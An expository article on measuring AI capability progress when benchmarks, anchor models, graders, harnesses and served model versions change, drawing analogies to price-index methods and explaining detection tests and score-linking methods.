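# Measuring AI capability progress when the reference systems keep changing

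## What capability trends are measured against

Researchers track AI progress by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the scores by date. These standard tests are called benchmarks, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. Each score also depends on something other than the model being tested, such as the choice of questions or an older model used for comparison. These are called reference systems. If a reference system changes between two measurements, the difference in scores reflects both that change and any progress in the models.

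The scores of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, illustrate how large that change can be. On release day, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, gave the model 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, then a weighted average of ten benchmarks. A week later the company revised the index, and Fable 5 scored 60 on the new version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By September, after further revisions, its score was 50.

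A model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. The weights behind a product name can change, but if they did not change here, the whole fall of about fifteen points came from the index. In the June revision, the company swapped in harder tasks, dropped a benchmark that no longer clearly separated the leading models, and changed how much each remaining test counted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about five points below Fable 5 both before and after the revision, so comparing models within one version of the index still worked. Comparing scores across versions of the index could be badly misleading. Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, scored 53 in September, which looks like a loss of twelve points against Fable 5's June score of 64.9 but is a gain of three over Fable 5 on the September scale.

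Freezing the index permanently would not help for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to the research group Epoch AI. The best models then all score near the top, and the test no longer distinguishes them. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in September that it had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable through several big launches, but stopped waiting because the leading models were improving so fast. An earlier revision had lowered top scores from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. Anyone who copies the scores therefore has to track which version of the index they come from. Raschka, who displays them in an online gallery of models, stores the date of each data pull and has his software check the index version before it updates a number.

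### Kinds of reference system

The most familiar reference is an older model, as in "ten points better than last year's". To keep that reference constant, an evaluator needs the same trained weights and the same running conditions, above all the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on low effort and 58 on maximum effort, a wider spread than most gaps between rival models, so a model's name without its effort setting is a poor reference. In its methodology, the company includes the setting when it defines a reference model, fixing GPT-5.5 "(medium)" at 1000 on one of its rating scales. A model or benchmark whose value is fixed so that other results can be placed relative to it is called an anchor.

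A benchmark stays the same if its questions, answer key, time limits and tools don't change. Artificial Analysis once raised the time limit on a programming benchmark from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow programs had been failing. An unedited test can still get easier for later models if its questions circulate online and end up in their training data. Private questions or answers reduce that risk, and they now make up 60 percent of the index.

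For tasks with no single right answer, such as writing a business report, evaluators have two models do the same task and a judge pick the better result. The opponents are the reference system, so a model's 70 percent win rate means little unless the reader knows which models it beat. This reference stays stable if the pool keeps the same members or if the rating method corrects for newcomers. For its index, Artificial Analysis gets some stability by freezing each model's rating when it adds the model.

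The judge, or grader, is usually a language model too, and it stays the same only if its version and instructions do. Evaluators cannot always keep the same version, because the companies that run the models retire them. Artificial Analysis, for example, had to replace Gemini 3 Pro Preview as a grader after its deprecation. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis changed three graders and updated the tasks of one benchmark. The largest resulting score increase that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2, which had been scored on the same index before.

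A human baseline measures AI systems against people's performance, and it stays fixed only if the people compared have the same skill, time and tools each time. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis set human experts at 1000 on its scale for office work. By October, it had switched the anchor to a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1600.

One score often depends on several reference points. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that makes up 15 percent of the index, uses a fixed set of tasks, pairwise opponents, panels of three judges and an anchor model. Changing any of these can change a rating.

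### How a price index works

Statisticians who measure inflation face the same problem. The products they track keep changing, because shops stop selling some and manufacturers improve others, but governments need one price series that covers decades.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* measures the average change in what urban American consumers pay for a basket of goods and services. The basket is a sample that represents everything households buy, from breakfast cereal to rent. The Bureau sets the index to 100 in a base period, 1982–84 for most series, so a value of 150 means that prices have risen by half since then. The index does not measure how expensive a place is. If one city's index is 200 and another's is 150, prices have risen more in the first city since the base period, but the second may still be more expensive to live in.

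Some items matter more than others, and the weights express this. (They have no relation to the trained weights of a model.) They come from surveys of what households spend. For most categories the agency then takes each item's price ratio, its price now divided by its price in the previous period, raises it to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

R = (new price₁ / old price₁)^w₁ × (new price₂ / old price₂)^w₂ × …

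A household spends 60 percent of its budget on bread and 40 percent on coffee. If bread rises from $2.00 to $2.10 and coffee falls from $4.00 to $3.80, then R = 1.05^0.6 × 0.95^0.4 = 1.0088, and an index of 100 rises to 100.88.

Each ratio has to compare prices of the same item. A matched-model index therefore follows only products on sale in both periods. "Model" here has its older sense, a make of car or washing machine. Matching prevents the index from counting a switch from cheap bread to expensive bread as inflation, but an item can't be matched once it is no longer sold.

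When a product disappears from a shop, the price collector looks for the closest substitute in the same shop, and an analyst chooses one of three treatments described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook for the *Consumer Price Index*. Suppose a phone costs $400 in May and is replaced in June by a better one at $460.

- Direct comparison: the analyst judges the two phones to be essentially the same, and the price has risen 15 percent.
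- Quality adjustment: the analyst puts a value on the improvement, say $50. The new phone would then have cost $450 in May, and the price has risen 2.2 percent. The value can come from manufacturers' costs or from hedonic adjustment, which uses a regression on product characteristics to estimate what each feature is worth.
- Imputation: the analyst finds no good way to value the difference, and assumes that the old phone's price moved as similar phones' prices did. If those fell 1 percent, the index records a fall of 1 percent. The new phone's own price enters the calculation only from July, with June as its starting point.

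The same two price tags yield +15, +2.2 or −1 percent, depending on a judgment about quality.

The basket and its weights also change over the years, and statisticians build the long series as a chained index, which the National Academies define as one "that links indexes for shorter periods". "Base period" can mean the period in which the index equals 100 or, as their glossary also uses it, the period in which the basket and the spending shares were set. Both senses matter for AI, where re-basing can mean new components, a new scale, or both. Chaining can also introduce an error called chain drift, in which the product of many short comparisons differs from one direct comparison of the first period with the last.

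### How far the comparison with prices goes

| Price statistics | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Product | Model version |
| Outlet | API provider (a company that sells access to a model over the internet) |
| Basket | Benchmark suite |
| Expenditure weights | Weights that the publisher of an index chooses |
| Base period | Anchor model or anchor benchmark |
| Products on sale in both periods | Overlap: models measured on both the old and the new version |
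| Quality change | Capability gain |

The first two rows apply almost literally to the market for AI services. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) treats models as products, API providers as sellers and benchmark scores as evidence of quality. The basket row is a looser match, because a shopping basket contains products, while a benchmark suite contains tests of the models. The last row also reverses the purpose, since price statisticians estimate quality change to remove it and isolate the price, whereas people studying AI progress want to measure the quality change itself.

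A larger problem is that capability has no natural unit. Four dollars is always twice two dollars, but a model that answers 60 percent of a test correctly is not clearly twice as capable as one that answers 30 percent. Points on two versions of an index don't convert at a fixed rate either. When Artificial Analysis moved its index from version 4.3 to version 5, the spread between effort settings doubled from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose from 20 points to 29, rather than the 40 that a fixed rate would have produced.

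A price index can weight bread by how much households spend on it, which a survey can record. Nobody has a comparable record of how much coding ability matters relative to scientific reasoning, so the publisher of a capability index chooses the weights. Artificial Analysis now gives a quarter each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. That choice is defensible, but it affects which model leads. On version 5 of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Opus led by four points on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, and Astra led by four on Terminal-Bench-Science. Each test made up 15 percent of the index. Moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would erase a one-point lead.

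Price statisticians also have two theories of what they are trying to measure. According to the IMF manual on consumer price indexes, the maker of an index must decide whether it should in principle be a cost-of-living index or a pure price index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the cost of living, meaning what a household would have to spend today to live as well as it did in the base period. Nobody can observe that amount directly, but it lets statisticians define bias as the difference between the published index and the ideal one. AI evaluation has no agreed ideal of this kind, so it is much easier to show that two capability indexes disagree than to show which is wrong.

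### Logits and item response theory

Percentages are an awkward scale for progress because they stop at 100. A ten-point gain from 50 to 60 percent removes a fifth of a model's errors, while one from 89 to 99 percent removes ten elevenths of them. The logit corrects for this. It is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of correct answers. The first gain is 0.4 logits and the second is 2.5. Near 100 percent, though, the logit magnifies noise along with progress. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.04 logits at a score of 50 and 0.7 at a score of 98, so a single faulty question can change a high score's logit substantially. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent have no finite logit.

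Item response theory (IRT) goes a step further and places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale. Epoch AI applies the idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which, as Epoch AI describes it, combines 41 of them into a single measure of general capability. The formula is

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and the slope α_b tells how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ turns a logit back into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above that should score 73 percent, and one twenty points above it 88 percent. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to the observed scores together. Models that took more than one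 test tie the tests to each other. In Epoch's data the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1 percent on a mock competition exam. GPT-5 on high effort scored 91 percent on that exam and 27 percent on FrontierMath, which is harder still. Neither model has a score on all three tests there, but between them they put the three in order.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which fits poorly when a model improves at code but not at mathematics. The data also don't determine the scale's zero or the size of a point, so someone has to choose both. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between them. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. In Epoch's table, the June 2024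 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 on medium effort scores exactly 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

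## How a named reference system changes

A researcher who wants to keep a reference model fixed can usually identify it only by name. A product name such as "GPT-4" is an alias that the company serving the model can point to new weights. Companies therefore also offer snapshots, which have a date or version number in their names and which customers expect to stay the same.

A model name can be redirected to a different model. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters, judging by the names. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting the switch from outside the company and then finding it in Together AI's public changelog. Requests to the old name still returned answers, so a customer who plotted scores under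 that name without reading the changelog would have attributed the new model's scores to the old one.

### The ChatGPT drift study

The best-known evidence that a system can change under the same name is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

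All 500 numbers were prime, however, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed this out and tested the snapshots on 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June one almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 switched the other way. On this reading, the models' default answers had changed, and none of the four snapshots could identify primes well in the first place.

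In the revised version, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4 still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6 to 76.2. This is a weaker rebuttal than it seems, because their composites were very different from the critics'. The critics had excluded numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not succeed by, for example, looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are divisible by 2 or 5. A model could score about 84 percent by calling those numbers composite and all others prime, since it would get every prime and 67 percent of the composites right. A score of 84 on this test is therefore weak evidence of an ability to check for primes, though this doesn't prove that the March GPT-4 used such a rule. Chen and colleagues read eight of its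 answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions.

The prompt asked the models to reason step by step before answering, but the June GPT-4 mostly ignored this, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. In a second experiment without that instruction, accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 percent. So about three quarters of the 33-point drop appears only when the prompt asks for reasoning.

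Whether GPT-4's habits or its abilities changed affects how to interpret the result, but either way it is no longer the same reference. A rival that scored 70 percent on the revised test in both months would have gone from 14 points behind GPT-4 to 19 points ahead. The study compared two versions that OpenAI openly labelled as different, so it does not show that OpenAI secretly altered a snapshot. But people who use the undated name may not notice when it switches from one version to the other.

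### Serving faults, compression and different hosts

The same weights can also produce different answers, because the output depends on the chips, the numerical software and how requests are routed between servers. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses. According to Chauvin and colleagues, who cite the company's postmortem, the faults went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

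A partial fault of this kind is hard to see from outside. Suppose a model normally solves 80 percent of a benchmark's tasks, but only 50 percent when requests go to a faulty server. If 16 percent of requests go to that server, the model's score falls to 75.2 percent. A researcher who takes the reference measurement while the fault lasts will overstate every later model's lead by 4.8 points. Someone who repeats the measurement after the repair will see the old model's score rise, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

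Providers also alter models deliberately to save money. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and computation but can change the answers. The issue is most visible with open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies therefore host. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 endpoints, each being one model as served by one provider. Nine companies used these endpoints to offer four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024.

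The researchers collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each endpoint and from Meta's published weights, then compared the answers character by character. If answers differ more between the two sources than within each source, the sources are probably not serving the same thing. They accepted two common levels of numerical precision as genuine and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both.

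Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every one. (The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.) Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test is less informative about how much a benchmark score would change, which is the practical question for trends. Differences in text explained about 39 percent of the variation in differences in coding accuracy, so some endpoints returned quite different answers but scored about the same.

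Hosts also change what they serve. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that the models assigned to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, none of them among the 19 OpenAI endpoints. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, while the other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, about four times the rate. All 34 affected open-weight models, so publishing a model's weights evidently does not guarantee that it stays the same when somebody else runs it.

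These are still suspected changes, because the providers did not confirm them. Of the four that the researchers contacted, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### How a detection test works

The method that detected the Mistral switch relies on how language models choose tokens, which are short pieces of text. A model computes a score for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the choice. If the scores of two tokens differ by d, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are e^(d/T). A difference of 0.05 gives nearly even odds of 1.05 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but odds of 148 to 1 at a temperature of 0.01.

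Two tokens with exactly equal scores remain a coin toss at any temperature above zero. At a very low temperature, a prompt that produces such a tie is therefore extremely sensitive, since even a slight change in the weights will break the tie and make one token a near certainty. Exact ties ought to be vanishingly rare, but Chauvin and colleagues found many in practice. They attribute this to rounding and to small random variations in how servers process requests. Their test has five steps:

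1. Send the endpoint many very short prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature. Keep five prompts for which the first token of the answer varied.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and count the first tokens. One prompt might give "yes" 25 times and "no" 25 times.
3. Come back later, for example the next day, and send each prompt three times.
4. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies and halve the sum. Three times "yes" gives ½ × (|1 − 0.5| + |0 − 0.5|) = 0.5. Two "yes" and one "no" gives 0.17. A token never seen before, three times in a row, gives 1.
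5. Average over the five prompts and follow the average from day to day.

If nothing has changed and every prompt is an even coin toss, the average will be around 0.25. If the ties have broken, it will be 0.5 or more. Three identical answers can also occur by chance, with a probability of one in four for each prompt and about one in a thousand for all five. To avoid mistaking chance for a persistent change, the researchers counted a change as persistent only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days.

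They found eight such changes at 53 endpoints in 23 days. That is 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, compared with 0.86 in the 2025 study. The difference doesn't show that providers have become less stable, because the two studies used different tests, thresholds and selections of endpoints.

Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. In trials on deliberately altered small models, the method scored 0.9 on area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best earlier method that also relied only on visible output scored 0.88 and cost 30 times as much. However, the researchers found suitable prompts for only 78 percent of 131 endpoints, and the method fails if a provider hides the model's reasoning, because the tester then never sees the first token.

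Other tests suit other kinds of access to the model. Hourly tracking of probabilities costs even less, at 14 cents a year, but only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached on the marketplace OpenRouter returned the probabilities it needs. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank test for testers who have a trusted local copy of the model. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the API and about a hundred from the local copy, then checks where the API's answer ranks among them by probability. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be evenly spread. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each available tool when given the same set of requests.

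A positive result from any of these tests shows that the output has changed, but not whether new weights or new chips caused the change, or whether the model has become better or worse. The sensible response is to rerun the benchmark on the reference model.

### Effort settings, harnesses and graders

A test of an agent product also depends on the harness, the software that supplies the model with instructions, tools and a record of its earlier work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its coding agent in the spring of 2026:

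- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program appear frozen. It told users in the product and reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug. After a session had been idle for an hour, the program discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every further turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
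- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the line on April 20.

None of these changes affected the API. A benchmark that called the models directly would have shown no change, while a trial that used Claude Code would have shown a decline and a recovery, even though the model weights stayed the same. Anthropic struggled to see the problem at first because each change affected different users at different times and its internal evaluations did not reproduce the problems users reported.

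Since the repair, Claude Code has run Opus 4.7 at "xhigh" effort by default and older models at "high". A researcher who compares Opus 4.6 and 4.7 at their default settings therefore measures the new weights and the extra effort together. That is a fair way to compare the products, but comparing the models requires recording the effort settings and correcting for them. The system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, can change as well. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

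A grader that is a language model can change in all the same ways. *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for professional agents, used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The judge graded each answer to the 50 recruitment tasks from 1 to 5, and *xbench* converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 100, so a difference of one grade became 25 points. A new judge that scored just five tasks one grade higher would add 2.5 points to an agent's average. In the May 2025 results, only 2.3 points separated third place from sixth.

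Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, was also one of the models tested, and the researchers warn that it may have scored itself too highly. It scored 60.6 on recruitment, ahead of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.3. If this bias accounts for part of that lead, replacing the judge would make Gemini 2.5 Flash appear to get worse. Readers of the leaderboard wouldn't know the judge had changed unless the evaluator told them.

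### Retirement

Eventually the company stops serving the reference model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) finds that developers announce a version's retirement after a median of eleven months and stop serving it after sixteen. Companies have little reason to wait longer. In the paper's data from OpenRouter, where customers can switch models easily, a leading version loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period. By the time the developer announces its retirement, it has one-fortieth of its peak share.

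Sixteen months is short for a reference, and benchmarks often last longer. An evaluator who tests once a year can include a typical version in at most two rounds, and has roughly five months after the retirement announcement to run any remaining comparisons. Retirement is public, unlike most of the other changes, but it leaves a gap in the data because evaluators can't run a retired model on tests written after its withdrawal or match it against new opponents in head-to-head ratings.

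Agent products are even harder to preserve, because a company may replace the old version with the new one. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem for xbench with a table of three imaginary products tested every two months. Each round can rank the products available at the time. But as old versions go offline and the tasks change, the rounds share fewer versions and tasks, and the rankings alone no longer show how much the products have improved. The websites that agents search also change, so the same agent may score differently on the same task.

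### How papers name the models they test

The problem gets worse when researchers do not write down what they tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and other fields. The audit used a language model to extract the details and had the full text of about a quarter of the papers. Of the papers with full text, 18.4 percent gave the date of the evaluation. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2 percent stated whether it was on. *Frontier Lag* also cites a separate audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found more complete reporting, with 96.9 percent naming the model version and 50.9 percent giving the date.

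Many papers identify the model they tested only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor classified 810 papers from 2025 as testing GPT-3.5 or something older, but only 174 of these named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest gave no version, and Gringras and Salahshoor counted "ChatGPT" without a version as the June 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of these papers may well have tested a newer model.

The audit's main result is that the median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best one available at the time. If a bare "ChatGPT" is read according to the paper's date instead, the gap shrinks to 9.01. Missing evaluation dates affect the gap far more. Where a paper gave none, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers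 it to 3.83. Under all of these assumptions, papers lag behind the best models and the lag is growing, but its size depends heavily on the evaluation date, which four papers in five leave out.

A one-day difference in a model's release date can change the result. The audit also measured how far tested models fell short of a stronger model from the same family released within 90 days of them. Of the 4,014 papers that qualified, 2,588 involved GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 and GPT-4 of March 2023. The researchers' data place these releases 90 days apart, but OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 places them 91 days apart, outside the limit. Using OpenAI's date reduces the median shortfall from 12.63 points to 8.54.

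Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for reporting the snapshot, evaluation date, reasoning mode, tools and similar settings. Completing it would take authors very little effort. It can't recover what earlier authors never recorded, and even a complete description of a retired model does not make the model available again.

### Keeping a reference fixed

Using a dated snapshot is the easiest precaution, and it often works. Chauvin and colleagues tracked the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o hourly between June and December 2025 and detected no change. But a snapshot lasts only as long as the company serves it, and a host can redirect a versioned name, as happened in the Mistral case. A snapshot also fixes only the weights, so the servers, the default effort and the harness can still change. Evaluators should set the effort explicitly, record the harness version and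 run a cheap test for model changes alongside the benchmark.

If a model's outputs are archived, an evaluator can apply a new grader to them, even after the model is retired, and see how much of a score change comes from the grader. The archive can't show how the model would have answered a new question. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, which is partly why others could examine the prime-number result so closely.

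A researcher who downloads a model's open weights can run any future test on that model, and no company can withdraw the copy. The software and chips still need to stay the same, or the researcher has to check that changing them makes no difference. Most users cannot afford to run the largest open models themselves and must use a host, with the uncertainties that Gao and colleagues describe. Developers keep the weights private for many of the models that people most want to use as references, so researchers cannot save copies of those.

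When a reference model has a scheduled retirement date, evaluators can do an overlap run before then. They run the outgoing model and its replacement on the same tasks, with the same harness, effort and grader. Ideally, they also run the outgoing model on the next version of the benchmark. If it scores 62 on the current version and 48 on the new one, those scores are evidence of how the two scales relate. However, the new version has to be ready before the model is retired, and one model is weak evidence for a conversion because later models' scores may not drop by the same 14 points.

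## Joining an old score series to a new one

A model that has run on both versions of a benchmark makes it possible to build a link, which converts scores on the new scale into units of the old one. An evaluator builds one in four steps:

1. Find the overlap, meaning the models with scores on both versions, and check that each model ran with the same effort setting and tools both times.
2. Decide what stays constant between the versions, such as the ratio of the two scores or the difference between them.
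3. Estimate that constant from the overlap models.
4. Apply it to the models that have only a new score.

People often skip the second step without noticing, because dividing one score by another feels natural. But the choice can change the answer by more than ten points.

### Ratio, additive and logit links

Suppose model B scores 60 on the old version and 36 on the new one, and model C, tested only on the new version, scores 54. What would C have scored on the old version?

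- A ratio link assumes that old scores are a fixed multiple of new ones. For B the multiple is 60/36 = 1.67, so C gets 54 × 1.67 = 90.
- An additive link assumes a fixed difference. B lost 24 points, so C gets 54 + 24 = 78.
- A logit link assumes a fixed difference in logits, which is the same as a fixed multiple of the odds. B's odds of a correct answer were 60 to 40 (1.5) on the old version and 36 to 64 (0.5625) on the new one, so the old odds are 2.67 times the new. C's new odds are 54 to 46, or 1.17. Multiplying by 2.67 gives 3.13, which is a score of about 76.

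The three links agree at B's own score and diverge on either side of it:

| New score | Ratio link | Additive link | Logit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| 36 (model B) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 54 (model C) | 90 | 78 | 76 |
| 70 | 117 | 94 | 86 |
| 90 | 150 | 114 | 96 |

Progress from B to C is 30 points with the ratio link and 16 with the logit link. A later model that scores 70 on the new version gets 117 from the ratio link, which is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100. The additive link also gives scores above 100 when the new score is above 76. The logit link always stays below 100, but that doesn't mean it is correct.

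The right link depends on how the new version became harder. If the test's designers kept a sample of the old questions for 60 percent of the new test and filled the rest with questions that no model can solve, every score falls to 0.6 of its old value and the ratio link is exact. That assumption no longer holds once any model scores above 60. If, on a 100-question test, they instead replaced 24 questions that every model had answered correctly with 24 that none can answer, every model loses 24 points and the additive link is exact. The logit link suits a test that became harder throughout, with every model's odds of success falling by the same factor.

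Sometimes the conversion follows from how the new test was made. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. For version 5 of its index, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and scored models on the other 40. A model that solves all 30 easy questions and a share y of the hard ones would score (30 + 40y)/70 on the full set. GPT-6 Astra's 72 percent on the hard questions would become 84 percent on all 70, and Claude Opus 5.5's 61 percent would become 78. The gap would shrink from eleven points to about six. Because the formula has both a multiplier and a constant, neither a ratio link nor an additive link would reproduce it. The formula overestimates the score of any model that misses some of the easy questions.

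Usually nobody can derive the formula like this, so a second overlap model is needed to choose between links. In the example of B and C, suppose model A scored 40 on the old version. The ratio link predicts that it will score 24 on the new version, the additive link 16 and the logit link 20. If A actually scores 20, the logit link fits both A and B. A straight line through the two points also fits, but it converts C's 54 to 82.5 on the old version, while the logit link gives 76. Two overlap models can rule out some links, but they can't show which link holds above the range they cover, where the newest models usually are.

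### How many overlap models, and which ones

With a single overlap model, anything peculiar to that model becomes error in the link. The model may be unusually good at the questions that were dropped, or may have had a lucky run. If the difference between old and new scores varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 4 points, an additive link based on one model has a standard error of 4 points. Averaging over four models reduces it to 2, and over sixteen to 1, as long as their errors are independent. Models from the same developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so a link based on four of them may be little more precise than a link based on one.

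When Artificial Analysis cleaned up AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and hallucination, scores fell unevenly. The average fall was 2 points but the median was only 0.6, so a few models must have dropped much further than the rest. An additive link based on the average fall would add more than three times as much to a new score as one based on the median.

The spread of the overlap models matters too, especially for a link that estimates a slope as well as a constant. If such a link is a straight line fitted to n models with new scores x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, the standard error of the line at a new score x is

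SE = s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line. The second term grows as x moves away from the overlap models, and shrinks as they spread out. Take s = 3 and a new model that scores 54:

| New scores of the overlap models | Standard error at 54 |
|---|---|
| 30, 32, 34, 36 | 14 points |
| The same four scores, two models at each | 10 points |
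| 12, 20, 28, 36 | 5 points |
| 20, 32, 44, 56 | 2 points |

Testing four models of very different strength helps much more than doubling the number of similar models. The best overlap includes at least one model as strong as those whose scores need converting. An evaluator who can make only a few extra runs should choose a weak model, a middling one and the strongest available. The formula assumes that the straight line is correct, so it leaves out the 6.5-point difference between the line and the logit link in the example of A, B and C.

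### When no model has run on both versions

The simplest remedy is to create an overlap by running an old model on the new version or a new model on the old version. Running a new model on the old version works even after every old model has been retired, as long as someone has kept the questions and the grader. It reveals little if the old version is saturated, because models with a wide range of abilities can all score 98 on it.

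Shared questions can link an old series to a new one, as shared models can. Exam boards repeat some questions from one year to the next and use them to judge whether the new candidates are stronger or the new paper is easier. The blogger datamager, who built an AI index on the same principles, points out that the SAT, an American university entrance exam, changes its questions every year and still keeps scores comparable. However, the SAT was redesigned in 2016, and comparing scores across that change requires a conversion table. For AI, the repeated questions also have to stay private.

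An index can also share whole benchmarks with its predecessor. Four benchmarks in version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index carried over unchanged to version 5, where they make up 35 percent of the weight. Two models that never appeared on the same version can be compared on those four, but the comparison doesn't cover the other 65 percent. If two versions of an index share nothing, other benchmarks that both groups of models took may connect them, as they do in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

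The remaining way to join the two series is to assume how much the leading score changed between them. Suppose the best model scored 60 on the old version in August and a different model leads the new version with 50 in September. Setting 50 equal to 60 assumes that nothing improved in between. Setting it equal to 61, because the leading score had been rising by a point a month, assumes that the trend continued. This resembles the imputation that price statisticians use when a product disappears, but it is a poor way to study the pace of progress because it rules out any jump at the changeover. It is more honest to plot two separate series with a visible gap.

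Globaia, whose website charts the leading AI companies' progress since 2023, ran into this problem in November 2026. It had been using the Artificial Analysis index, but version 5 re-scored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023. Globaia could have used those models to link the versions, but it would have had to apply the link to models far weaker than any scored on both. It switched to Epoch's index instead.

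### The re-basings of the Artificial Analysis index

For their December 2026 study of how fast AI models lose value, Zhang and colleagues needed a capability score for every model sold since early 2024. They took the scores from monthly copies of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in the Internet Archive and from the company's data feed. They couldn't use the composite index as it stood because its scale kept changing. They count three named versions since 2024 and at least five more re-basings that left the name unchanged. The median ratio of new to old scores for the same models ranged from 0.56 to 0.88, so a model with 50 points would typically have dropped to between 28 and 44, depending on the revision.

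They can detect a re-basing even if it isn't announced. For each pair of consecutive copies, they divide every model's later score by its earlier one and take the median of the ratios. Since a model's weights do not change, the median should stay near 1. If it suddenly drops to 0.75, the scale has changed. They use the median so that a few retested models don't cause a false detection. They count an individual benchmark as a new version if more than half of the models that appear in both copies have different scores and the median change is at least one percentage point.

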